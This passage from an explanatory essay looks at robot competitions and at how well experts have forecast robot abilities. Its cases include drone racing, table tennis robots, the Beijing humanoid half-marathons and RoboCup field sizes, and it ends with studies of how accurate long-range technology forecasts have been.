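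The most important condition is probably that the robot must work in "your own kitchen". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, considers the transfer of skills to new settings the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a robot fail, and that each step towards more general ability seems to take about ten times as much data. Epoch AI also finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but speed matters less because a robot can work while its owner is out.

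Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least 6. His new estimate is still a minimum, so even after such a large error he does not treat the medals as proof that a product is close.

### Missions for flying robots

The International Aerial Robotics Competition, which requires fully autonomous robots, began at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1991. Its organisers choose a mission that no flying robot can yet do, repeat it until a team succeeds, and then set a harder one. Because the mission stays essentially the same, the contest measures how long a fixed problem takes to solve, which most other contests do not.

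| Mission | Task | Years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry a metal disc from one side of an arena to the other | 1991–1995 | 5 |
| 2 | Find and identify drums of toxic waste | 1996–1997 | 2 |
| 3 | Search a disaster site for survivors | 1998–2000 | 3 |
| 4 | Fly 3 km, find a building and send a sensor inside, within 15 minutes | 2001–2008 | 8, not completed in full |
| 5 | Explore the inside of a building without GPS | 2009 | 1 |
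| 6 | Find a memory stick in a building and swap it for a decoy | 2010–2013 | 4 |
| 7 | Herd robots on the ground across a line | 2014–2018 | 5 |

Missions normally stay open until a team completes them, but the organisers ended the fourth mission before any team had done so. By 2008 teams had shown every part of it separately, but none had put the parts together within 15 minutes. The organisers thought it was only a matter of time before a team did. They may well have been right, but team members in other contests have often found it harder to combine working parts than to build them, as Correll and colleagues did at the first Amazon contest. The eight years are therefore a minimum, and averaging them with the times for the other missions will underestimate how long such problems take.

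The six completed missions took 3.3 years on average, as did the first three. A forecast based on that average in 2001 would have predicted that a team would complete the fourth mission by about 2004, which was at least four years too early. A forecaster who then expected another long wait would have been wrong about the fifth mission, which a team completed in its first year.

There is no clear trend towards faster solutions. The organisers made the missions harder as the flying robots got better, so the lack of a trend doesn't mean that the robots improved slowly. How long each mission took to solve depends partly on how well the organisers judged what would be just out of reach.

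### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

In September 2007 the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology contests, and Google offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. That prize would fall to $15 million after 2012 and expire at the end of 2014.

No team was ready by either date. The organisers moved the final deadline to the end of 2015, then the end of 2016, then the end of 2017, and finally 31 March 2018. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and the prize expired without a winner.

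Both original dates, the end of 2012 and the end of 2014, count as "missed". The extensions don't make them "changed before it fell due", because anyone could still check on each date whether a private robot had landed on the Moon, and none had. Like the expiry date of DARPA's desert prize, though, these dates were deadlines, not forecasts.

Money was a large part of the problem. The Israeli finalist, SpaceIL, eventually spent about $100 million on its mission, five times the first prize, and teams had to raise at least 90 per cent of their funds from private sources. Teams also had little chance to learn from failure, because one that crashed on the Moon would have to build and launch another lander. Stanford's team, by contrast, could test its car in the desert before the 2005 race.

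Several contestants carried on without the prize. SpaceIL's lander crashed in April 2019. Landers from the Japanese company ispace, which had run another of the final teams, crashed in April 2023 and June 2025. Odysseus, built by the American company Intuitive Machines, which had not been a finalist, was the first private lander to succeed. It landed in February 2024, more than eleven years after the original deadline for the full prize, but tipped over. Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed upright in March 2025.

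Neither Odysseus nor Blue Ghost would have won, because neither could travel 500 metres across the surface. Unlike the contestants, both companies also had NASA as a customer. The agency had begun to pay private companies to carry its instruments to the Moon, and its contract for each of these missions was worth about $100 million or more.

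## When robots have beaten people at physical contests, had experts expected it?

Robots outran people about two years earlier than experts had expected. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners by about 2028, and in April 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than any person ever had. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as fast as shop staff by about 2022, which did not happen. Robots have also beaten champion drone pilots and professional table tennis players, though often under conditions that suited the robots.

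### Drone racing

Racing drones are small four-rotor aircraft that fly through a series of gates. A human pilot steers by remote control while watching video from the drone's camera through a headset. An autonomous drone must estimate its own position and speed.

At a 2019 contest for autonomous drones, the two best entries took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track, according to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). The same team's system, Swift, raced three human champions in 2022. Swift estimated its position from a camera and a motion sensor, and corrected the estimate whenever it recognised the corners of a gate. A small neural network then set the thrust and rotation. The network had learned to race by reinforcement learning in a simulation, which the team made more realistic by adding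 errors measured on real flights.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races, taking 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. If Swift and the champions were equally good, it would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 per cent of the time, so the results show that it was on their level but not that it was better. Swift also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or with the other drone. Swift had no information about its opponent's position, and flew just as fast when it was comfortably ahead.

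Swift raced under fairer conditions than drones in earlier experiments. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a drone that outpaced the same three pilots in June 2022, but with near-perfect knowledge of its position from an external motion-capture system. Swift used motion capture only during preparation and relied on its own sensors in the races. The pilots had a week of practice and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power.

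Swift still had a map of the course and had trained only on that course. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and could sense accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 images per second compared with Swift's 30. They could also keep racing after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. A change in lighting could also make Swift fail.

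Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, wrote a commentary on the paper. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, he thought that to beat people in any racing environment, a drone would also have to handle wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones. In April 2025, less than two years later, his own group won a tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. The win is consistent with his view, because the tournament was indoors and removed only some of the obstacles he listed.

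The organisers in Abu Dhabi built the drones, gave each a single camera, and banned motion capture even in preparation. Teams could not measure the track precisely, but according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, an account by MRS, one of the competing groups, they received maps and training data in advance. The course had eleven gates, and a race lasted two laps.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Delft drone beat three former world champions in successive knockout rounds. None of the three pilots finished their race against it. The drone finished the first race in 17.18 seconds and the second in 16.59, but recorded no time in the final. It was probably still faster than the pilots, since the best times two of them managed in their other heats were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

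Other autonomous drones did worse. In two heats, a human won because the robot failed to finish. The Delft team had trained several versions of its controller and found that the faster ones crashed more. The version that won the separate time trial crashed in two of its seven flights because hard turns overloaded the motion sensor, a fault the team then corrected in software. In a race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone hit a slower one it was trying to overtake because it could not detect other drones.

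Researchers have since worked on group racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports races between several autonomous drones and a champion pilot. The fastest autonomous lap took 5.10 seconds and the pilot's fastest took 5.19, a difference of less than 2 per cent, which is a small margin to call "superhuman" on speed alone.

### Table tennis

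*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that played table tennis at the level of a good amateur. The robot, an industrial arm on rails that let it move sideways and towards the table, played 29 people it had never faced and won 13 matches. It beat every beginner and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. A professional coach, who was also one of the paper's authors, rated the players beforehand and refereed the matches.

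The researchers changed the rules to suit the robot. It could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could score until the robot had returned the ball. Nobody scored if the ball went more than about two metres above the table, where the cameras could not see it, or if the robot stopped to protect itself. Two cameras tracked the ball and another twenty tracked the opponent's bat, which had to be fitted with lights.

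Some of these rules helped the humans too. Skilled players could try risky serves without losing a point for a fault. But the robot's main weakness was in the rallies, where it returned only about half of balls with some backspin and almost none with heavy backspin. Players who mentioned backspin when describing their tactics were more likely to have won.

The match results make the gap between amateurs and advanced players look larger than it was, because small differences in skill add up over a match. The robot won 34 per cent of points against advanced players. If each point is independent and games go to 11 points with a two-point lead required, it would win about 6 per cent of games and less than 1 per cent of best-of-three matches. A robot that won 55 per cent of points would win about 69 per cent of games and 77 per cent of matches. Steady improvement in a robot's play can therefore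 look like a sudden breakthrough to anyone who counts only matches.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, reached professional level less than two years later. It plays by the sport's official rules and can serve. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite amateurs who trained about 20 hours a week, but lost both against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. In December it beat three of four new opponents, losing only to one of the two professionals among them, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

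Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight more professionals with current or past world rankings. The results below come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026):

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | No | 75%, then 100% three weeks later |
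| Nagao (women's) | 195 | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | No | 100% |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | No | 0% |

Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic team silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results support her estimate for women better than her estimate for men. A man ranked 50th would usually beat players whose best rankings were 99th and 296th, but Ace lost most of its matches against Ryuzaki and every match against Ono. Ace may have improved by the time Hirano played it, seven weeks after the Ono matches.

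Ace may have benefited because the matches were short and every opponent was new to it. DeepMind's robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, then did less well in the second as people got used to it. Hirano said she could not read Ace's intentions or put it under psychological pressure, as she would with a human opponent. Professionals who could study Ace for months might find a weakness. Shiomi did no better when she faced it again, but Sony was improving the robot between matches.

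Ace also tracks the ball differently from a person, using nine high-speed cameras and three additional sensors, according to Particle.news' *Sony AI's Ace Robot Defeats Elite Table Tennis Players in Regulated Matches*. By 2026 it could locate the ball in about 8.5 milliseconds. It hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce as much spin.

After the matches of April 2025, Sony's researchers aimed to beat a ranked professional by the time they published those results a year later, and they succeeded. But the company did not announce the goal until June 2026, after reaching it. Their success is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting, because readers would probably not have heard of the goal if the robot had kept losing.

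Sony AI (2026) also called Ace the first robot to beat elite players in a competitive physical sport. Swift had beaten champion drone pilots almost four years earlier, so the claim holds only if drone racing is not a physical sport. Pilots hardly move, but the drone has to deal with real air, gravity and obstacles.

### The Beijing half-marathons

The first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in Beijing in April 2025, mostly tested whether they could finish. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds and needed three battery changes. UNB's *Beijing race* (2026) reports that six of the 20 teams completed the course. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* reports 21 entrants and describes robots that fell repeatedly or whose heads came off.

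A year later, more than 100 teams entered. A humanoid made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before, according to Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*. The robot averaged almost 7 metres per second, more than three times as fast as the previous year's winner.

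The organisers let teams choose between remote control and autonomous navigation, and about 40 per cent chose autonomy. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which decided the race. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that a remote-controlled robot of the same model as the official winner finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, adjusted to almost 58 minutes. The official winner navigated by itself, so the comparison with Kiplimo does not depend on human steering.

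It depends more on what people think a running race should test. Robots and people followed the same route, but China Daily (2026) notes that they ran in separate lanes, so the robots did not have to get through a crowd of runners. A motor does not tire as a muscle does, though it can overheat and the robot's battery can run down. The course was still a reasonable test of a robot's balance, because Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) mentions more than ten types of terrain on the route through the city.

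### What researchers had forecast

Ten years before the Beijing record, the best-known survey of AI researchers included a question about running. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and several universities contacted people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and published the answers of 352 of them in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Each person was asked about only a few of the 32 milestones, so roughly 30 people answered each of the three questions about robots.

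| Milestone | Even odds by | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 km "through city streets using a bipedal robot body" | About 2028 | A humanoid has beaten the human record over 21 km | Met early, if a longer race counts |
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | About 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but usually much more slowly | Missed |
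| Assemble "any LEGO set", given the pieces and instructions, with non-specialised hardware | About 2025 | Robots can join bricks and build simple models | Missed |

At its average pace in Beijing, the Honor robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes. Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 world record for 5,000 metres on the track was 12 minutes 35 seconds. The robot has not raced the fastest people over 5 km, so a strict judge could wait until it does. But it averaged that pace over more than four times the distance, so it would probably win.

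The survey's definition of feasible makes the milestone easier to reach. Researchers were to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, even if none had chosen to, so running may have become feasible up to a year before the 2026 race. The definition also makes the two misses less certain, because a laboratory might have been able to build a fast laundry folder but not tried. That is not very likely for laundry, since several companies have worked hard on it.

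In late 2025 Physical Intelligence's robots folded an inside-out T-shirt for Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics, but Holson allowed them ten times as long as he had taken himself. A shop worker also folds many kinds of garment, one after another, with few failures. The LEGO milestone is harder still because it covers "any" set, and the largest sets have thousands of pieces. A robot that could build a small house from twenty bricks would be far from meeting it.

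None of these errors is very improbable, since the forecasts gave only even odds of meeting each milestone by its date. With only three milestones and about 30 answers to each, the results could partly reflect who happened to answer. The respondents were also experts in machine learning, and many had probably never built a robot.

Forecasts of general AI are less useful for judging expectations about robots. Metaculus, a website where people publish and update forecasts, has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from instructions and also pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. Forecasters give one date for all of these together, so they may expect robots to be able to assemble the model much sooner.

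### Moravec's generations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made some of the most specific long-range forecasts about robots. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for Scientific American in December 1999, he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart. He compared each generation's abilities to those of an animal:

| Generation | Date | Comparable animal | Main advance |
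|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | Simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish |
| Second | 2020 | Mouse | Learning from experience |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulation of the world |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec based the dates on computing power. He estimated how much computing an animal's brain does by scaling up from the retina, then worked out when an affordable computer would match it. The hardware part of the first forecast was correct, since ordinary desktop computers passed the speed he thought necessary before 2010.

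Moravec's first forecast was missed. By 2010 millions of homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but these were small discs that did one job, whereas he had expected a machine the size of a person that could do several. In late 2026, robots that do a range of chores are still not in wide use in ordinary homes. Fast enough computers were necessary, but people also had to work out how to program a robot to do chores such as dusting a shelf.

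Moravec expected robots to become competent at simple housework before they learned to rehearse, but these later abilities arrived in a different order. Swift and Ace learned from experience and practised in simulation, which he had assigned to the robots of 2020 and 2030, yet neither could do a chore such as taking out the rubbish. Rehearsal made robots excellent at a few sports, but engineers had to build each simulation for a single task, and housework remained difficult.

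### Which way the errors run

Forecasts about robots have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Carmakers promised driverless cars too soon, while Rodney Brooks's date for driverless taxis that let riders choose their destination was about eight years too late. Jacky Baltes expected a humanoid to need 40 years to beat a child in a race, and Holson expected household tasks to take robots longer than they did. Adding ten years to every forecast would have corrected some of these errors and made others worse.

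The 2016 survey suggests that researchers were too cautious about speed and agility, and too hopeful about handling objects. Moravec's failed forecast about housework fits this pattern. A plausible reason is that engineers can simulate a rigid drone or a running robot fairly accurately, so a neural network can practise for the equivalent of years without breaking anything. D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained each of their robot's basic strokes for about 2.4 billion simulated steps. Cloth is harder to simulate because it can fold in countless ways, and two shirts of the same size may behave differently.

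Simulation alone was not enough, even in sport. DeepMind's robot played more than 50 people over three months so that its simulated opponents would hit the ball as real ones do. Sony's researchers needed shots from professionals before Ace could learn to return them. A table tennis robot can collect such examples quickly because each rally provides several, the table is always the same size, and it is obvious who won the point. A household robot gets fewer attempts in an hour, and a person may have to judge whether it has tidied a room properly.

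Holson's Humanoid Olympics do not fit a simple division between agility and handling. Making a sandwich and turning a sock inside out both involve handling soft objects, yet robots did them sooner than he had expected. The difference may be that he required only one successful video of a particular task, while the survey required robots to handle *any* LEGO set and to match the speed of a typical employee. Running a known route is also a narrow task. If so, forecasters have underestimated what robots can do when prepared for a particular test, and overestimated how well they will do the same kind of work in general.

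The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations, because most of the successes in sport involved narrow tasks, while most of the disappointments in housework involved broad ones. A broad test of agility would help. If a humanoid could run safely through an unfamiliar, crowded street in the rain, that would suggest the main difficulty lies in handling objects. Racing drones could be tested similarly under the conditions De Croon lists, which include wind and unfamiliar gates. The Delft drone recognises gates by their rectangular shape, and Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that human pilots adapt to differently shaped gates without training.

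## How well can a future date be read off a contest record?

A contest record alone is a poor guide to any date more than a few years away. Forecasters can *extrapolate*, or extend a past trend into the future, but the result depends on the kind of growth they assume. The same two field sizes from robot soccer can put humanoids on a full-size pitch in about 2042 or about 2339. Studies of past technology forecasts suggest that numerical trends predict dates better than opinion does, but in one of these studies, only about one in seven forecasts made more than ten years ahead came close to the right year.

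### Field sizes and team sizes

In 2013 the smallest humanoids played on a field of 24 square metres. Gerndt and colleagues record that the league enlarged it by 125 per cent the next year, to 54 square metres. The largest field in use in 2026 covered 308 square metres, according to Hasselbring and colleagues. A standard professional pitch of 105 by 68 metres covers 7,140. (The league's draft plans use a pitch 2 metres wider.)

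Suppose that the field grows by the same percentage every year. Between 2013 and 2026 it became 12.8 times as large (308 ÷ 24), which works out at 21.7 per cent a year. To reach full size it has to become another 23.2 times as large (7,140 ÷ 308). The number of years this takes is

*n* = ln 23.2 ÷ ln 1.217 ≈ 16

so the robots would get a full-size pitch in 2042.

The organisers added 284 square metres in 13 years, or about 21.8 a year, and have another 6,832 to add. If they add the same area every year, that would take 313 years, until 2339.

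Two measurements are not enough to tell which assumption is better. Straight-line projections even give different dates for the length and the area of the same field. The length grew from 6 to 22 metres, about 1.2 metres a year, and at that rate it would reach 105 metres in 2093. The table shows the same calculation for the number of players on each side.

| Measure | Measurements | Date with steady percentage growth | Date with steady yearly addition |
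|---|---|---|---|
| Field area | 24 m² in 2013, 308 m² in 2026 | 2042 | 2339 |
| Field length | 6 m in 2013, 22 m in 2026 | 2042 | 2093 |
| Players per side, smallest class | 2 in 2005, 4 in 2014 | 2027 | 2045 |
| Players per side, regular matches | 2 in 2005, 5 in 2026 | 2044 | 2068 |

None of these dates is a forecast of what robots will be able to do, because organisers choose the field size and walking speed is only one of their reasons. According to the RoboCup Humanoid League's 2022 draft, few teams have room to practise on a full-size pitch, and building eleven robots would cost a team too much. A field could therefore stay small for years after robots are good enough for a larger one.

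The two fields were also for different robots. Those on the 2013 field could be at most 60 cm tall, while those that played eleven a side on the largest field in 2026 could be up to 125 cm. The smallest field in use in 2026 covered 54 square metres, the same as the small robots' field in 2014. Extrapolating from the smallest field would therefore give a forecast of no growth, with robots never playing on a full-size pitch.

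The team sizes are just as hard to interpret. A straight line through the figures for 2005 and 2014 adds one player every four and a half years and reaches eleven in about 2045. Two teams of eleven humanoids played an exhibition match in 2026, some nineteen years sooner. Assuming steady percentage growth instead gives 2027, close to the actual date, but that method had already failed by 2019, when it implied nearly six players a side and the smallest class still had four. Whether the 2026 match reached the goal of eleven a side also depends on whether exhibitions count. In their regular matches that year, the same robots played with at most five on each side, and a straight line from 2005 to that figure reaches eleven in 2068.

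Measurements of the robots would be a better basis for a trend, because a committee cannot change them by a vote. The 2022 draft defines several, including peak speed (the greatest distance a robot covers in five seconds), approach time (the time it takes to cover the last metre before a kick), and accuracy (the difference between where the ball was aimed and where it went).

The same draft would give teams two years' notice of each larger field, and four enlargements separate a field of roughly the 2026 size from a full pitch. If each announcement had to wait for the previous enlargement, the field could not reach full size before 2034, however good the robots were. The new Humanoid Soccer League may not keep the notice rule. If it does, 2034 is an earliest date that follows from a stated procedure, unlike 2042.

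### What new hardware does to a trend

The eleven-a-side match came soon after teams began to buy much better robots, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from earlier team sizes. When new hardware causes a jump, a trend fitted only to the years before it gives dates that are too late. Including the jump in the fit may give dates that are far too early.

Beijing's half-marathons for humanoids show the second error. The winning speed rose by a factor of 3.2 between 2025 and 2026. If it rose by the same factor again, the 2027 winner would finish in under 16 minutes, averaging 80 km/h. The 2025 and 2026 winners came from different makers, so the gap between their times mostly reflects the difference between two machines and is a poor measure of how much robots improve in a year.

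Committee decisions can also cause jumps in the record. A forecaster who had only the soccer field sizes for 2013 and 2014 would have calculated growth of 125 per cent a year and expected a full-size pitch by 2020.

It is safer to treat the years after a jump as a new series. Hasselbring and colleagues write that their main goal in 2026 was to get everything running on their new robots. Better software could therefore bring quick gains on the same machines in 2027, then slower ones as teams approach the limits of the motors. The record is of little use for predicting when the next jump will come. A widely used small robot went on sale in 2011 and the new humanoids reached the contests in 2025, and this single interval of fourteen years is not enough to estimate how often such robots appear.

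### Five ways a record can mislead

Even a long series of results can give a false picture of what robots can do.

| Source of error | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| People report the best run, not the typical one | Robots that won medals in the Humanoid Olympics succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts | Count every attempt, including abandoned ones |
| Teams fit the design to the test | The winner of DARPA's 2015 disaster contest rolled across flat floors on its knees | Add a related task that teams see only on the day |
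| Organisers change the rules as robots improve | RoboCup removed the coloured goals that had helped robots find their way | Repeat an old test unchanged every few years |
| Organisers prepare the surroundings | The map for DARPA's Urban Challenge gave the position of every stop sign | Test at an unfamiliar site and report the hours of preparation |
| People remember famous successes and forget failures | DARPA's desert race is much better known than the aerial mission that its organisers ended after eight years | List every contest of the same kind before looking at the results |

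These errors can bias a forecast in either direction. Good runs, specialised designs and prepared surroundings make robots look closer to general use than they are. Looser rules also exaggerate progress, but stricter rules hide it. A forecaster therefore has to work out which errors apply to each contest.

The first error grows with the number of teams. Suppose each team has a 10 per cent chance of completing a course, independently of the others. With 4 teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). With 22 equally capable teams, it is 90 per cent (1 − 0.9²²). RoboCup's division for the largest robots grew from 4 teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026, so its best result would probably have improved even if the typical robot had not.

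The median team's result depends much less on the number of entries, though it can still be misleading if many beginners join, as often happens when good robots go on sale.

An old test would be easy to repeat in robot soccer. The 9-by-6-metre field of 2014 is still in use, so the league could compare speeds and kicks on it over more than a decade. It would need to use the same ball and surface, because the artificial turf introduced in 2015 made kicked balls stop much sooner.

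### How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

A forecaster can also estimate the odds of a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. For dated claims about robots, an obvious reference class is earlier technology forecasts. Researchers have checked several large collections of these and found very different success rates, mainly because they used different tests.

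Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method or on eight other attributes, such as the time horizon (the years between the forecast and the predicted event). The work grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *brycetech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) reports that analysts first verified 310 forecasts, then extracted 2,279 from 300 documents in an extension completed in 2012 and verified 1,055 of them. More than half of the forecasts in the extension went unverified, and the results may not hold for them.

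In this study, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 for 2010, that meant between 2007 and 2013. By this test, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. The drop is larger than it looks, because longer forecasts have a wider window. The window is three years for a five-year forecast and twelve years for a twenty-year forecast.

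The same test applies to the forecasts of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. They gave even odds that a robot would outrun the fastest people by about 2028. A margin of 30 per cent on that twelve-year forecast is 3.6 years, so the record run of April 2026 falls inside the window. Their forecast for folding laundry, about 2022, failed when its window closed in late 2023. Their forecast for assembling LEGO sets, about 2025, could still succeed until the autumn of 2027.

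Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best at predicting *when* something would happen. Expert-based forecasts contained the most events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen. Herbert Simon's chess forecast fits this conclusion, since he was right about the event but wrong about its date.

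Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Forecasts about robots have similarly erred in both directions.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. The average score was 0.76.

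This does not contradict the 14 per cent, because the test was far easier. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, sold the system or used it even experimentally. A system that appeared fifteen years early counted as much as one that appeared on time, so the score measures whether the forecasters were right about the technology but hardly measures their timing. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning statements that something might be possible into statements that it would exist. They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation.

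Two of the statements concern ground robots. One was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and six of the eight scores that Kott and Perconti print for it are a full 1. The other was that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout, and seven of its nine scores are a full 1. Yet the US armed forces had badly missed their 2015 target for unmanned combat vehicles. Both verdicts are correct because the assessors accepted a prototype anywhere in the world, while Congress had wanted a fleet.

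Kott and Perconti found that scores differed most between fields. Forecasts about gathering, processing and sending information averaged 0.87, while those about physical effects, such as weapons, protection and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An older review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), found a similar difference. In that review, a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967, and rated fewer than half as good and timely. For computing and communications, the share was about 80 per cent, according to Kott and Perconti. They report the review's explanation that capability and cost in those fields were already following steady trends in 1967.

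Robots belong partly to each group, because they process information but also have to move and handle things. This may explain why Hans Moravec predicted computer speeds well but the arrival of household robots badly. None of these studies settles how often forecasts about robots alone succeed. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they could not explain the difference, and field of technology was not among the attributes that significantly affected accuracy. Kott and Perconti divided unmanned systems among several categories.

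*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, reviews the literature on long-range forecasting and concludes that we can learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks how many services count as "many". Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were.

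Muehlhauser's objection about difficulty matters most for contests. Forecasters can score well by predicting easy things, so a success rate means little unless it is compared with that of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with random guesses, but he found that comparison unconvincing. He also commissioned the same researchers to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a copy of his review with full footnotes, he advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up study, partly because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

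His criticisms are sound, but they weaken some findings more than others. The exact success rates are not very reliable. The finding that forecasts are less accurate over longer periods is easier to believe, because more can go wrong in twenty years than in two, and research on shorter forecasts shows the same pattern. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, ordinary participants did about as well as chance on yes-or-no questions a year before the questions closed, and were almost always right just before they closed. The best forecasters did substantially better than chance even a year ahead.

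The 14 per cent figure from these studies cannot be used as the chance that RoboCup will meet its 2050 goal, which was set more than fifty years in advance. Kott and Perconti note that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

### The objection that a grand challenge is only a spur

Many roboticists would say that a grand challenge should be judged by the technology it produces rather than by whether it is met on schedule, because the goal exists to make people solve problems along the way. Robohub's *What has twenty years of RoboCup taught us?* (2017) quotes RoboCup's mission statement, according to which even the first, modest subgoal would produce technology for a broad range of industries.

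Hiroaki Kitano, one of RoboCup's founders, says in the slides *Essence of Moonshot Project* that Kiva Systems was founded to apply soccer-robot technology to warehouses. Amazon bought the company for $775 million and built its robotics business on it. If Kitano is right, robot soccer had helped to change an industry by 2012, when its humanoids were still playing three a side. Someone who checked only whether the robots were on course for 2050 would have missed this.

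National Academies reviewers defend even real forecasts in a similar way, writing that accuracy, although desirable, "is not necessarily required for a successful forecast". A forecast can be useful if it leads an army to prepare for the right threat, even if the threat arrives five years later than predicted.

The objection is right about RoboCup's final goal, which its founders never meant as a forecast. But the Kiva example is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a founder with an interest in RoboCup's reputation, and picking one very successful company is the fifth error in the table above. A fair assessment would need to include all the companies that grew out of robot soccer, the cost of nearly thirty years of research and travel, and whether somebody would have built warehouse robots anyway. Kiva's robots rolled on wheels across flat floors, so the early wheeled leagues contributed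 more to them than the goal of beating the World Cup winners with humanoids did.

A promise of useful by-products is also a prediction that people can check. Kitano advises organisers to set milestones that bring the first gains within three to five years. This test is much shorter and clearer than the 2050 goal, and a programme that produced nothing useful in its first decade would have failed it.

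People also treat these goals as forecasts. In a 2017 Robohub article, the investor Oliver Mitchell wrote that a robot victory over human World Cup players was close. The largest humanoids at that year's RoboCup were still playing one against one. An aspirational date does some harm if it misleads investors or officials, even if it was not intended as a forecast.

The objection gives anyone estimating a date a reason to set aside the official schedules and look at the robots' measured speed, accuracy and failure rate. These measurements remain good evidence even if the goal was only ever meant to motivate.

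### Measuring robots directly

Researchers now try to measure trends in robot ability without relying on contest results. One method they could adapt comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR has mainly used this measure for software tasks, and the horizons have grown quickly enough to attract a lot of attention.

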